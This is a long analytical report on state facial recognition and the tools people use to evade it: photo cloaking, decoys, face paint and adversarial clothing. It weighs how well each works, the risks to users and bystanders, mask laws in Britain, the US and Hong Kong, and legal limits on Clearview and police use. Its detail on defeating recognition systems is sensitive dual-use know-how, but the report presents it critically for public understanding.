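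On these figures, a person on the list who walked past the Chelmsford vans undisguised had about an even chance of being missed. If passes were independent, the chance of being missed three times in a row would be about 12% (0.493³). In practice they aren't, because someone with a poor reference photo is harder to recognize every time.

Crowds also hid people. On the busiest day of Mansfield's trial, the software recognised 77% of the volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of the taller ones, probably because other pedestrians blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones.

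The threshold also affects disguised people. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, or one in 250,000. At the false alert rate in Mansfield's test for a watchlist of 10,000, there would have been about 500. A stricter threshold would explain much of the difference, since false matches disappeared in his test when the threshold was raised from the default of 0.6 to 0.64. But more disguised people also go unrecognized at a stricter threshold. With Corsight's software, raising the threshold from 55 to 63 lowered correct identifications from 89% to 83%.

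British police also search stored images after an event. Mansfield notes that these searches use no threshold, so a strict threshold setting protects no one in them. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes a later test of an algorithm for this kind of search, intended for a new national facial matching service. DIGIT reports that another laboratory test, of the software that searches the Police National Database, found false matches for 5.5% of Black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people.

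### Clearview AI

Of the three systems, only Clearview uses reference photos that users can alter. 404 Media still describes Clearview's collection only as "billions" of images, so the 2020 count of more than three billion is a minimum for its current size. Clearview has sold its software to local, state and federal authorities in the United States, mostly for criminal investigations.

An investigator can use any picture as the query, such as the protest still in Ahmed's case. Cloaking could affect such a search if Ahmed and everyone who photographed him had cloaked their pictures before Clearview copied them, and if the cloaking still worked against Clearview's current model. A face covering at the protest would have been more useful, because it would have altered the query image regardless of what was already online.

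Police can also use Clearview to get to official records, as when Ahmed's name led them to his driving licence number. An investigator can then compare the suspect with an uncloaked licence photo.

### Several frames of video

A camera takes many pictures of each person who walks past. Corsight's software treats the run of frames in which someone is visible as one appearance and keeps only the best match:

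score = the largest S(qₜ, r) over all frames t and all watchlist photos r

Here qₜ is the embedding of the face in frame t, r is a stored embedding, and S is the software's similarity score. Suppose Ana wears a snood that holds her similarity at 0.6 for 39 frames, but it slips in the fortieth, which scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the software raises an alert. Petrelli and colleagues gave each clip the name that came up most often, so a single frame would rarely have decided their result. The disguises they tested might therefore do worse against a system that keeps the best score.

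Police custody files often hold several pictures of people arrested more than once, and the National Physical Laboratory cites guidance that suggests enrolling every picture to improve the chance of a match. Old photos and friends' photos also improve the chance of a match in a web search, even if the person in them posted nothing, as in the Capitol riot case.

### Narrowing the list of suspects

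Number plates, phones and clothing can identify a person without using the face at all. More often, they make the face search easier by cutting the number of people it has to consider. The National Physical Laboratory uses a simple rule for small false alert rates:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

FPIR is the false alert rate, N is the number of photos on the watchlist, T is the threshold and c is any multiplier. A watchlist one tenth as long produces about a tenth of the false alerts. The operator can then lower the threshold to catch more people with weak scores, such as people in disguise.

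| Photos on the list | Threshold | Correct identifications | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| 18,000 | 45 | 93.8% | 0.12% |

A shorter list can also weaken a disguise by removing the strangers who would hide the disguised person in a large database. In the earlier example, a search with Ana's disguised picture returned a stranger, Dan, once he was in the database. If other records show that Ana was in the street that day and Dan was not, the operator can leave him out, and Ana comes first again.

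Number plates are the best-documented way to identify someone whose face is hidden. According to 404 Media, the company Flock has more than 80,000 cameras across the United States that photograph passing cars and log the time and place. Police ran more than 160,000 nationwide searches in one two-week period. ICE has its own phone app for searching plates and can combine the results with records from the data broker Thomson Reuters. A masked driver's plate still leads to the car's registered owner, who usually has a licence photo on file. Swearingen's patterned Toyota suggests that a print can confuse a Flock camera, but few people would cover a car in one.

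An agency could narrow the list in the same way if it obtained records of which phones were near a protest, and a disguise doesn't affect those records. According to 404 Media, officers can filter people by location in Palantir's case management tool, though it is unclear whether the data come from phones. ICE has also paid $2 million to Paragon, whose software breaks into phones to read messages. The software is mainly useful against someone the agency has already picked out.

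Clothing lets an operator follow a person from one camera to another. In the Columbia paint case, the mask worked in every frame where the suspect wore it, but police used the clothes to find a frame where the suspect wasn't wearing it. The Palantir tool can also filter by scars, tattoos, and hair and eye colour, which a snood or glasses may leave visible.

Gait recognition compares how people walk, using measurements such as stride length and arm swing. It could in principle recognise someone whose face is fully covered. There is much less public evidence that British or US police use it than that they track number plates or clothing, so it is a weaker reason to doubt that a disguise will work.

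### The person who checks the match

People make the final decision in most of these systems. Neil Basu, a former head of British counter-terrorism policing, emphasises in the Home Office's announcement that a police officer decides what to do after each live alert. Reviewers are often poor at comparing strangers' faces. Policing Insight cites error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests in which people judge whether two photos show the same person.

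An adversarial pattern computed to shift an embedding has no special effect on a human reviewer, who can also use clues that the software ignores, such as a tattoo, a coat or a companion. A reviewer who sees a long list of candidates, as the marshal did in Ahmed's case, can still find a disguised person whom the software ranked fortieth, or choose the wrong person.

### Which tool affects which images

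The table lists each kind of tool against the sources of an operator's images. The first two image columns cover reference photos, and the other three cover query images.

| Tool | Passport, border and arrest photos | Photos on the web | Officer's phone | Live street camera | Recorded video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking (Fawkes, LowKey, FaceCloak) | No effect | Can work on photos cloaked before posting, until a newer model resists it | No effect | No effect on a watchlist of police photos | Helps only if police search cloaked web photos |
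| Decoys (FoggySight) | No effect | Can push clean photos down the results, with up to dozens of decoys for each | No effect | No effect | Helps only if police search the web |
| Face paint, snoods, printed glasses | No effect | Only in photos that show the disguise | Officer can ask the wearer to remove it | Can prevent a match | Can prevent a match until a newer model succeeds |
| Infrared-blocking glasses | No effect | No effect | No effect in visible light | Little effect by day, some on infrared cameras at night | Same as the live camera |
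| Patterned clothing | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can hide the body from some detectors, but not the face | Fails if another detector finds the wearer |

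## What do people risk by using these tools, and whom else do they affect?

A tool that fails can leave its user worse off than having no tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this criticism of Fawkes and LowKey. People who care so much about privacy that they post no photos of themselves may start posting if they believe a cloak protects them. The operator then gets photos it would never otherwise have had, and nobody can take them back once a newer model resists the cloak.

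### Do people trust cloaks too much?

The evidence is mixed. *Face-Off* (2020), which introduced another photo-altering tool, had 100 online workers upload a photo of their choice and showed them an altered version. The strength of the alteration had little effect on whether the privacy-conscious workers chose to post the altered photo. This fits the charge, but doesn't show how many of them would have posted nothing without the tool.

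Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, interviewed 15 people in the United States, asking each to bring five photos they had thought of sharing but held back for privacy reasons. The participants tried Fawkes, LowKey, pixelation and emoji stickers on their own photos. Many doubted that Fawkes and LowKey protected them, and only one reacted well to the results and wanted to use such tools again.

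However, their doubts were a poor guide to whether a tool worked. Many distrusted the cloaks because they could still recognise the face, but a cloak is meant to leave the face recognisable to people. Some preferred heavy pixelation because they could see what it did. Someone who judges protection by how altered a photo looks can't tell a working cloak from a useless one, and may put too much trust in a tool that changes the photo visibly.

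The decorative filters of Lagogiannis and colleagues show how that could happen. In a survey of 630 people, participants found Moon the most acceptable filter. Moon is a black-and-white effect that changes the photo more than Fawkes or LowKey does. But the survey used a version of Moon trained against only one recognition model. The table shows how often three models still matched a filtered photo to its original.

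| Version of the Moon filter | ArcFace | VGGFace | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ArcFace only (shown in the survey) | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Trained on ArcFace and VGGFace | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The version people liked gave almost no protection against VGGFace and little against Facenet. The second version gave far more protection, but the stronger filters could alter the nose or add ghostly shapes around the person, so the team left them out of the survey. The survey page labeled the altered photo "filtered for privacy protection".

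Lagogiannis and colleagues accept the criticism that these tools can give users false confidence, but argue that critics apply the wrong standard. Security engineers usually protect a system that has at least as many resources as its attackers. A citizen facing a government has far fewer, so the researchers judge the filters by whether they provide cover, buy time, allow deniability and express protest. Their defence depends on users getting "adequate risk communication".

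Emily Wenger, who helped develop Fawkes, told The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that media coverage had inflated people's expectations of the program, and that people emailed the team to ask why it didn't solve all their problems. She and her fellow developer Shawn Shan agreed that a new recognition model would always be able to defeat their latest version. They defended Fawkes by saying it raises the operator's costs. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who posted photos because they expected to stay anonymous.

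### Effort, price and appearance

Lagogiannis and colleagues write that, despite the early interest in Fawkes, few people regularly use cloaking tools on the photos they share. They blame the visible marks the tools leave on photos.

The interviews by Logas and colleagues support that explanation. One participant thought LowKey made them look diseased, and another compared the Fawkes result to a zombie. Others disliked how the tools changed their skin colour or apparent age. One person had spent about 40 minutes on make-up before a photo to avoid looking as if they had a moustache, and LowKey added a hint of one. The one participant who was pleased, a transgender woman, found that the filters had softened her brow and jaw.

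In the survey of 630 people, LowKey's photos were among the least acceptable, even though they were the closest to the originals by the usual measures of similarity. This contradicts designers' usual assumption that users are happier with smaller changes. All four decorative filters scored higher on average than Fawkes and LowKey, but only Moon's lead over both was statistically clear in each of the survey's two rounds. Participants rated photos of strangers and took about two minutes, so the scores show what people say they would accept, not what they would use for a year. Fawkes and LowKey can also take up to 15 minutes to run, but participants did not have to wait because the team prepared the photos in advance.

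Worn tools are more of a burden. Wenger and colleagues point out that a user has to wear them everywhere a camera might be, and that every group of tools in their survey disrupts the user's life in some way. Some are also expensive, like Cap_able's $770 knitwear. Lagogiannis and colleagues' photo filters each take only one to three seconds to apply, but nothing comparable exists for clothes or face paint.

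### Being noticed

An altered photo can attract the attention it was meant to avoid. The transgender participant who liked her filtered photos worried about having to explain them to friends and family, because saying why she wanted privacy would be risky.

Operators may notice cloaking too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might target people caught using cloaked photos, though they give no example. Their detector was nearly perfect in tests, but cloaks are rare. If one photo in 10,000 were cloaked and the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of uncloaked photos, then among a million photos it would find nearly all of the 100 cloaked ones and also flag about 2,000 uncloaked ones. About 95% of its alarms would be false. A single flagged photo would therefore be weak evidence of cloaking, but someone with 30 photos who followed the tool designers' advice to cloak every one would stand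 out clearly.

Lagogiannis and colleagues reply that someone who uses a decorative filter can claim to like the look. That excuse should satisfy a person who asks about the photo, but it may not help against software, since an operator could train a detector to tell these filters from the ordinary ones they imitate.

Police have stopped people who hid their faces from facial recognition cameras. In early 2019 the Metropolitan Police tried out live facial recognition in Romford, east London, having said that they would not necessarily view people who declined a scan as suspicious. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reports that a man read the warning signs, pulled his jumper over the lower half of his face and walked past with his head down. According to Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who was there, a plainclothes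 officer followed him, and a group of officers then pulled him aside and demanded identification. He handed it over, swore at them and got a £90 fine. Observers also saw police stop a student who had pulled up his hood.

The police account differs. A spokesperson said officers stopped a man who was acting suspiciously, and that he then became aggressive and made threats. Thompson (2019), in *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*, adds that a BBC crew filmed the incident. In both accounts, the man was fined for disorder, not for covering his face. But hiding from the camera led to a stop in which officers learned his name from his identification, so he lost his anonymity anyway. The reports describe only a few stops during one trial, so they don't show how often this happens.

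### Laws against covering the face

In England and Wales, covering one's face near a protest can now be a crime in itself. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) reports that the offence of concealing one's identity in a police-designated area came into force on 29 June 2026, as part of the Crime and Policing Act. Police can designate an area if a protest there involves crime, or is likely to, and the designation would help prevent it. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), a legal analysis of the bill, explains that a designation lasts up to 24 hours and that police can extend it by another 24. The penalty is up to a month in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both, according to the civil liberties group Liberty.

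Police could already order people in a specified area to remove a face covering under a 1994 law. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order offences factsheet* explains that someone could obey the officer, walk to another area and put the mask back on. Under the new offence, police don't have to give an order first.

In the House of Lords, Lord Strasburger objected that people could commit the offence without knowing it. The government answered that police must give written notice of the place, the period and the nature of the offence (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A passer-by who joins a march halfway could still miss the notice.

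The law allows a defence for people who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons, but not for people who want to avoid facial recognition. The health exception does little for anonymity, because recognition software handles medical masks better than any other covering. It is less clear how the law treats face paint or printed glasses, which may fool software while leaving the wearer recognisable to people. The offence is so new that courts have had little time to settle such questions.

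Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police authorised the new powers to remove face coverings for events in London on 25 October. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reports a mask ban that covered both an anti-immigration rally in southern England and the demonstration against it. Local rules can also apply outside protests. West Bridgford Wire's *Nottingham face-covering restriction approved to start on 15 September* (2026) reports that Nottingham approved a restriction on the intimidating use of face coverings, starting on that date.

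In the United States, states and localities make the laws on masks, and many of these laws date from campaigns against the Ku Klux Klan. North Carolina has restricted masks in public since 1953. In 2024 its legislature narrowed the health exception to medical or surgical-grade masks worn to prevent the spread of contagious disease, and required wearers to remove them if a police officer asks. In August 2024 Nassau County, on Long Island, made it a crime to wear a mask in public to conceal one's identity, punishable by up to a year in jail, with exceptions for health and religion. A federal judge dismissed a challenge by disabled residents the next month because the health exception already covered them. That ruling left the wider question of anonymity open, but in 2004 a federal appeals court had upheld New York State's mask ban when a Klan group challenged it. The state repealed that ban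 in 2020.

Hong Kong's rule is broader. During the mass protests of October 2019, its government used emergency powers to ban face coverings at public gatherings, including lawful ones. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. People can plead a reasonable excuse, such as their job, religion or an existing medical condition. Police can also order anyone in a public place to remove a face covering for an identity check. A court struck the ban down in November 2019, but the Court of Final Appeal upheld all of it in December 2020.

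None of these laws concerns cloaked photos. Wenger and colleagues consider it unclear whether people may legally use tools against government systems in general, because a government search of licence photos may be authorised even if people don't want it.

### When the software names somebody else

A tool can make the software return no match or the wrong person. If the user has committed a crime, a wrong match could lead police to an innocent person. Wenger and colleagues, all four of whom helped design Fawkes, raise this criticism themselves. They add that the user's victims would suffer too, because police would be pursuing the wrong suspect. They offer no solution and say the problem needs urgent study.

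The danger to other people varies with the tool. Tools that keep photos out of the operator's hands, or keep the software from finding a face, don't point to anyone else. Decoys are meant to make a search return other people's names, though FoggySight's volunteers agree to this. Printed glasses can be designed to imitate a particular person, who has no such choice. A disguise that isn't designed to imitate anyone can also lead to misidentification. In Petrelli and colleagues' walking tests, one participant repeatedly came up as the wrong match for others.

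Poisoning can also cast suspicion on the user. In the earlier example, cloaking moved Ana's stored embedding from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8). Suppose a camera records a theft by Eve, a stranger who isn't in the database, and the embedding of her face is (0, −1). Her similarity to Ana's cloaked photo is 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.7 the software identifies Eve as Ana. Her similarity to the uncloaked photo would be 0, and the software would report no match. Such false matches may be rare, because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect the embeddings of cloaked photos to land far from those of all real faces.

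Lagogiannis and colleagues say they designed their filters to make the software miss the user, not to produce false matches. The right-angle target is not meant to pull the user's face towards another person's. But they measured only how often the software missed true matches, so their results don't show whether false matches rose.

### Does protection depend on skin colour?

It can, and not always in the direction one might expect. Merino and King (2024), in *Who Wore It Best?*, ran Fawkes on about 127,000 police-style photos of 26,000 Black and white Americans. They compared each cloaked photo with uncloaked ones of the same person, using the open ArcFace model and a commercial program. To measure the effect of the cloak they used d-prime, which in its standard form is

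d′ = (average score without cloak − average score with cloak) / √[ (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2 ]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two sets of scores. A larger d′ means that the cloak lowered the scores further, relative to how much they normally vary. Black men had the largest drop at every setting with both programs, followed by Black women. White men and women were roughly level. The cloaks also disturbed Black people's photos less for the protection they gave.

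A falling score doesn't necessarily mean a missed match, though, and the commercial program resisted Fawkes to some degree. Other tools may favour other groups. Wenger and colleagues cite research that found the same biases in protective tools as in facial recognition itself, and the light-emitting hat in Petrelli and colleagues' tests hid white participants better than Black participants.

If a disguise leads a search to a wrong name, the harm will probably also fall more heavily on people whom the software already confuses with others. Wenger and colleagues note that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour more often and that police often act hastily on partial matches.

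### People the police are looking for

Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that criminals can also use these tools, and that police use facial recognition to find wanted people and lost children. They compare the dispute over the tools to the one over encrypted messages, in which they think both sides have legitimate claims, and ask researchers to keep the consequences in mind.

The Independent attributes three of the eight arrests in the Romford trial directly to the cameras. One was of a 35-year-old man suspected of breaching a molestation order, a court order that protects someone from abuse or harassment. If he had worn a disguise that worked, the person protected by the order would have borne the risk.

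Most of these tools help a wanted person less than they help an ordinary user, because police often have uncloaked custody photos and are looking for that person in particular. The main exception is worn disguises, which can still defeat an automatic camera that nobody is watching closely.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues don't think misuse of their face paint is a strong concern, because a criminal can simply cover their face. They still withheld their collections of painted and generated faces as a precaution. Their argument is reasonable where masks are legal but weaker where they are banned, because a painted face might then be the only disguise someone could wear past an officer. Even so, the paint fooled the software too rarely on real faces to suit anyone with a strong reason to hide.

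## Can these tools be a lasting check on state surveillance?

Few researchers now expect a cloak or a patterned shirt to hide someone for years, but they still disagree about whether such tools can limit what a state does with facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can do that. Fawkes's designers think a tool is worth using if it makes mass recognition more expensive. Others value the tools mainly as protest and as a source of bargaining power.

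### The case for relying on law

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a cloak that fooled every future model wouldn't protect most adults, because uncloaked photos of them are already online. This is their strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on their test results. They conclude that "legislative rather than technological solutions are needed".

This is a strong argument against cloaking, but it doesn't apply to disguises. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues offer no evidence that laws restrain operators better than cloaks do.

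The review in ICLR Blogposts recommends technical tools as a stopgap, because laws come slowly and differ between countries. A cloak would work as a stopgap only if a law forced the operator to delete the photo before a newer model could identify the person in it. A disguise works better, at least where the operator doesn't keep the video.

### The case for raising the cost

The designers of Fawkes never promised complete protection. Emily Wenger told the University of Chicago that the program was about "giving individuals agency" when they had no other way to fight back. Ben Zhao said it made mass surveillance as hard as it was before deep learning, and evened the playing field "just a little bit".

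The strongest form of the argument for these tools concerns the operator's business. A company like Clearview profits because it can recognise almost anyone cheaply and without asking. A cloak could threaten that business by making unwilling people's photos less useful than those of people who consent, even if it can't defeat a determined operator. Some companies might then decide that scraping isn't worth the trouble.

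The argument depends on how much a cloak costs the operator, and a rough estimate suggests that it is very little. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech article about Clearview and the face search site PimEyes, gives a figure of 60 billion faces. If one graphics processor computes 1,000 embeddings a second and rents for $2 an hour, running the whole collection through a new extractor would take about 16,700 hours and cost about $33,000. With a processor ten times slower, it would cost about $330,000. The operator has to do this work anyway whenever it adopts a better model.

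Users spend more computing time than that. Fawkes took 54 seconds per photo on a fast graphics card, so cloaking 50 million photos would take 750,000 hours, about 45 times as long. Each user does only a small share of this computing, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that cloaks make recognition expensive.

According to the university's announcement of Fawkes, the program has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those that law enforcement uses. Fawkes could at most restrict companies that sell scraped faces to the police.

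### Five properties of a good tool

Some of the same researchers later surveyed the whole field. Wenger and colleagues list five properties that a tool should have besides working, and rate the tools that act at each stage of recognition on these properties. In the table, "achieved" means existing tools already have the property, "promising" means they have good potential to gain it, and "unclear" means they would need significant progress and might not succeed.

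| Property | Image collection | Preprocessing | Extractor training | Reference database | Query matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection lasts as recognition improves | Promising | Promising | Unclear | Promising | Unclear |
| Works for people with clean photos online | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Promising | Achieved |
| Needs no help from others | Unclear | Achieved | Unclear | Achieved | Achieved |
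| Causes the user little disruption | Promising | Promising | Promising | Promising | Promising |
| Has little effect on other people | Achieved | Achieved | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

No group of tools has achieved lasting protection, which Wenger and colleagues call the field's main goal. Only six of the 25 ratings are "achieved", and no stage has more than two of these.

The "promising" ratings for lasting protection assume that the tools keep out or corrupt every photo of a person, from both the web and physical cameras, which users can hardly ensure. According to the survey, Clearview once identified someone from a photo that showed only their faint reflection in a mirror. The rating for the reference database, the stage that Fawkes targets, looks especially generous because the same survey cites evidence that an operator who keeps adapting may always defeat the tools at that stage.

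Disguises, which interfere with matching a new image to the reference database, work best when the database photos show the person undisguised. Their long-term rating is "unclear" partly because operators can add the new images to the database. US border authorities already do this with pictures of foreign travellers.

Wenger and colleagues suggest two ways to make these tools last longer. Designers could find perturbations that come with a mathematical guarantee, which nobody has yet done for this purpose, or they could interfere with the camera instead of trying to fool a neural network. Protesters in Hong Kong, for example, shone lasers at cameras. A newer model can't recover a face that the camera never recorded, but a laser works only while somebody is aiming it.

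### The case for protest and pressure

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum judge such tools by whether they work long enough to serve their purpose, rather than whether they last. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. One of their examples is chaff, the strips of foil that aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The echoes soon faded, but the aircraft needed only enough time to get through. Lagogiannis and colleagues judge their photo filters by a similar standard.

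The comparison with chaff works for a live camera, which has a few seconds to recognise a passer-by, but not for a posted photo, because an operator with a copy can wait years for better recognition software.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, develop a related idea, which they call protective optimization technologies. These are tools that people outside a system use to counter its harm when its operator won't cooperate. They include printed glasses and face camouflage among their examples. The general problem is to

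minimise the cost C(x → x′) and maximise the public benefit B(θ′) by choosing x′, where θ′ is the setting θ that maximises U(x′, θ)

Here x is the data people would normally give the system, x′ is that data after they change it, and U is the operator's gain. The last part of the formula represents the operator readjusting the system to the changed data, so people have to choose a change that still helps them afterward.

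Kulynych and colleagues apply this to Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The navigation app Waze sends drivers through the town when the nearby highway is slow. In their simulation, Waze starts rerouting drivers when highway traffic falls to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could slow selected streets by up to 75%, rerouting wouldn't start until highway traffic fell to about 19 miles per hour.

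This works because the streets really are slower. Waze looks for the fastest route, so a better version of the app would choose the same one. A cloak leaves the person's face unchanged, so a better recognition model gains accuracy by ignoring the cloak. The formula also gives the operator only one response, while an operator with stored photos can respond each time recognition improves. People who use face tools therefore have a harder problem than Leonia does.

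Kulynych and colleagues add that a tool can succeed even when the operator changes the system to defeat it, because the change exposes how much the operator depends on its power over people. But the public learns little from a change that the operator doesn't explain, such as the update to Microsoft's Azure service that defeated Fawkes.

Citizens have a harder time gaining bargaining power over the police than over a company. Uber drivers have switched off the app together to push up fares, which works because Uber needs drivers, but police don't need the cooperation of the people they scan. Citizens have more influence over the software's suppliers and the politicians who pay for it.

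Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, made a similar case for visible resistance, saying that adversarial clothing makes "a powerful, public statement" and encourages debate (Hill, 2026, *‘Adversarial clothing’*). *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports that Vollebak doesn't currently make such clothing. It also describes Urban Privacy, a label in Leipzig that sells large-scale prints and a phone pouch that blocks signals. The pouch would at least affect phone location records, which no disguise can do.

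The security writer Bruce Schneier worries that people will rely on anti-surveillance clothing. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he calls it "mostly security theater" because few sellers have tested it seriously and a software update can make effective clothing stop working. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, concludes that it works better as a privacy statement than as protection.

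The clothes can still work as protest when a detector finds the wearer, so technical tests can't refute this view. But a shirt with a slogan would make the same statement without giving wearers false confidence that they are hidden. There is also little evidence that the clothes have changed policy. Yaacov cites a poll in which about 60% of respondents saw facial recognition as another step towards a surveillance society in Britain, but police there are still expanding its use.

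### One person or the whole system?

Much of the disagreement comes from two different aims: hiding one person, and limiting the state by making recognition unreliable or too costly to use across the whole population. Zhao told the University of Chicago that the billions of photos already online were irrelevant, because other people's pictures don't affect a user's cloak. If he is right, one person's cloak doesn't protect anyone else either, and cloaking can check a whole system only if a great many people do it.

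Fawkes had about 500,000 downloads when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested it. If every download meant a different person who cloaked 100 photos, which is a generous assumption, an operator that scraped all of them would have about 50 million cloaked photos.

| Collection | Number of photos | Share that would be cloaked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview in 2020 | 3 billion | 1.7% |
| Vlačihová's figure for 2026 | 60 billion | 0.08% |
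| Photos uploaded worldwide in one day, according to Wenger and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 2.8%, or about 40 minutes of uploads |

Counting people gives a similar result. Wenger and colleagues report that the FBI's facial recognition searches cover nearly 200 million US residents. Imagine a scraped database covering the same number. If every download had been by one of them, one person in 400 would have used Fawkes. Suppose also that the software normally identifies 90% of people and that every cloak works perfectly. The software would then identify

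0.9 × (1 − 0.0025) = 89.8%

of people. To bring that down to 80%, about 11% of them, or 22 million people, would have to cloak every photo. That is 44 times as many people as had downloaded Fawkes, and each would also need friends, schools and employers to cloak the photos they post.

While cloaks are rare, an operator may not bother to defend against them, which helps the few people who use them. If 22 million people used one program, the operator would have a good reason to train against it and plenty of examples to train on. In 2020, some developers adapted their software to face masks within months, although the masks weren't meant to defeat it.

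Disguises also work better when many people wear them. One person's disguise can work on its own, but it makes the wearer conspicuous. If thousands of people at a protest cover their faces, no one stands out, and the police have many unknown people to identify instead of one. Hong Kong's protesters did this in 2019, and the government responded by banning masks.

### Have legal limits held up better?

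Unlike any of these tools, a law can protect people who take no precautions, cover passport photos and order an operator to delete what it has already collected. It can also continue to apply when the operator buys a new model. But it works only if the authorities enforce it and don't write exceptions for themselves.

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest general rules. Since February 2025 it has banned the building of facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

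- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act doesn't apply to national security, and it sets looser conditions for searches of recorded images. A search like the one that named Ahmed would not break the ban on live recognition, because police ran it after the event. The scraping ban would apply to the database behind that search.

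In March 2025, six weeks after the EU bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, including Pride marches. Rights groups argued that this broke EU law. Large crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway, and police later said they would not penalise the participants. The size of the crowd probably did more to protect the marchers than the EU rules did.

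#### Clearview's fines

European regulators have used older data protection law against Clearview. Privacy groups began a coordinated challenge in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021), and fines followed.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
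| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, and no regulator is known to have collected any of it. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. The privacy group noyb accused it of ignoring the decisions and filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in October 2025. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce its data protection rules, and writes that it is going badly.

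Fines also take a long time to collect from companies with European offices. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so much of that gap is due to delay. Clearview's fines are harder to collect because European authorities have no local assets to seize.

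The British case was still in court more than four years after the fine. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. UK data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, and Clearview argues that its technology doesn't do that. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues that serving foreign police doesn't exempt the company, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

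Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company has an interest in making the order sound drastic, but if the claim is even partly true, one enforceable order would do more than any cloak because it would remove photos already in the collection.

Courts in the United States have had more success, because Clearview is based there. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face data and lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union used that law to win a settlement in 2022, in which Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide and to keep it from Illinois police for five years. Police elsewhere remained free to use it. In a separate class action, people whose faces were in the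 database won a 23% stake in the company, so their compensation depends on Clearview doing well.

#### Local bans in the United States

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches. San Francisco police made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches.

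New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Post reported in 2025 that the city's police had since received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, and that the alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

City bans also don't bind the federal government. Minneapolis barred its own police from using facial recognition in 2021. Five years later, federal immigration officers used Mobile Fortify during their campaign in Minnesota.

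These bans had some effect. Five or 13 known searches over several years is a small number for a large police force, though the true number may be higher. The main failures came from agencies the bans didn't cover and from politicians who changed their minds. Virginia, for instance, all but banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again the next year.

#### Britain's promised law

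Police in Britain have used live facial recognition since 2016 without a law written for it. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office promised new legislation and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of "current and future technologies". A law that covers future software could avoid the weakness of a cloak, which may fail when the software changes. The plan responds to a public consultation and, according to the title of the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends beyond faces to "similar technologies".

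The rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises the government on surveillance, responded on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

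A law of this kind would also give police a firmer legal basis for using the cameras. Yaacov reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's main shopping street. How far the bill limits the police will depend on details such as who may go on a watchlist, how long police can keep pictures and whether the watchdog can stop a deployment.

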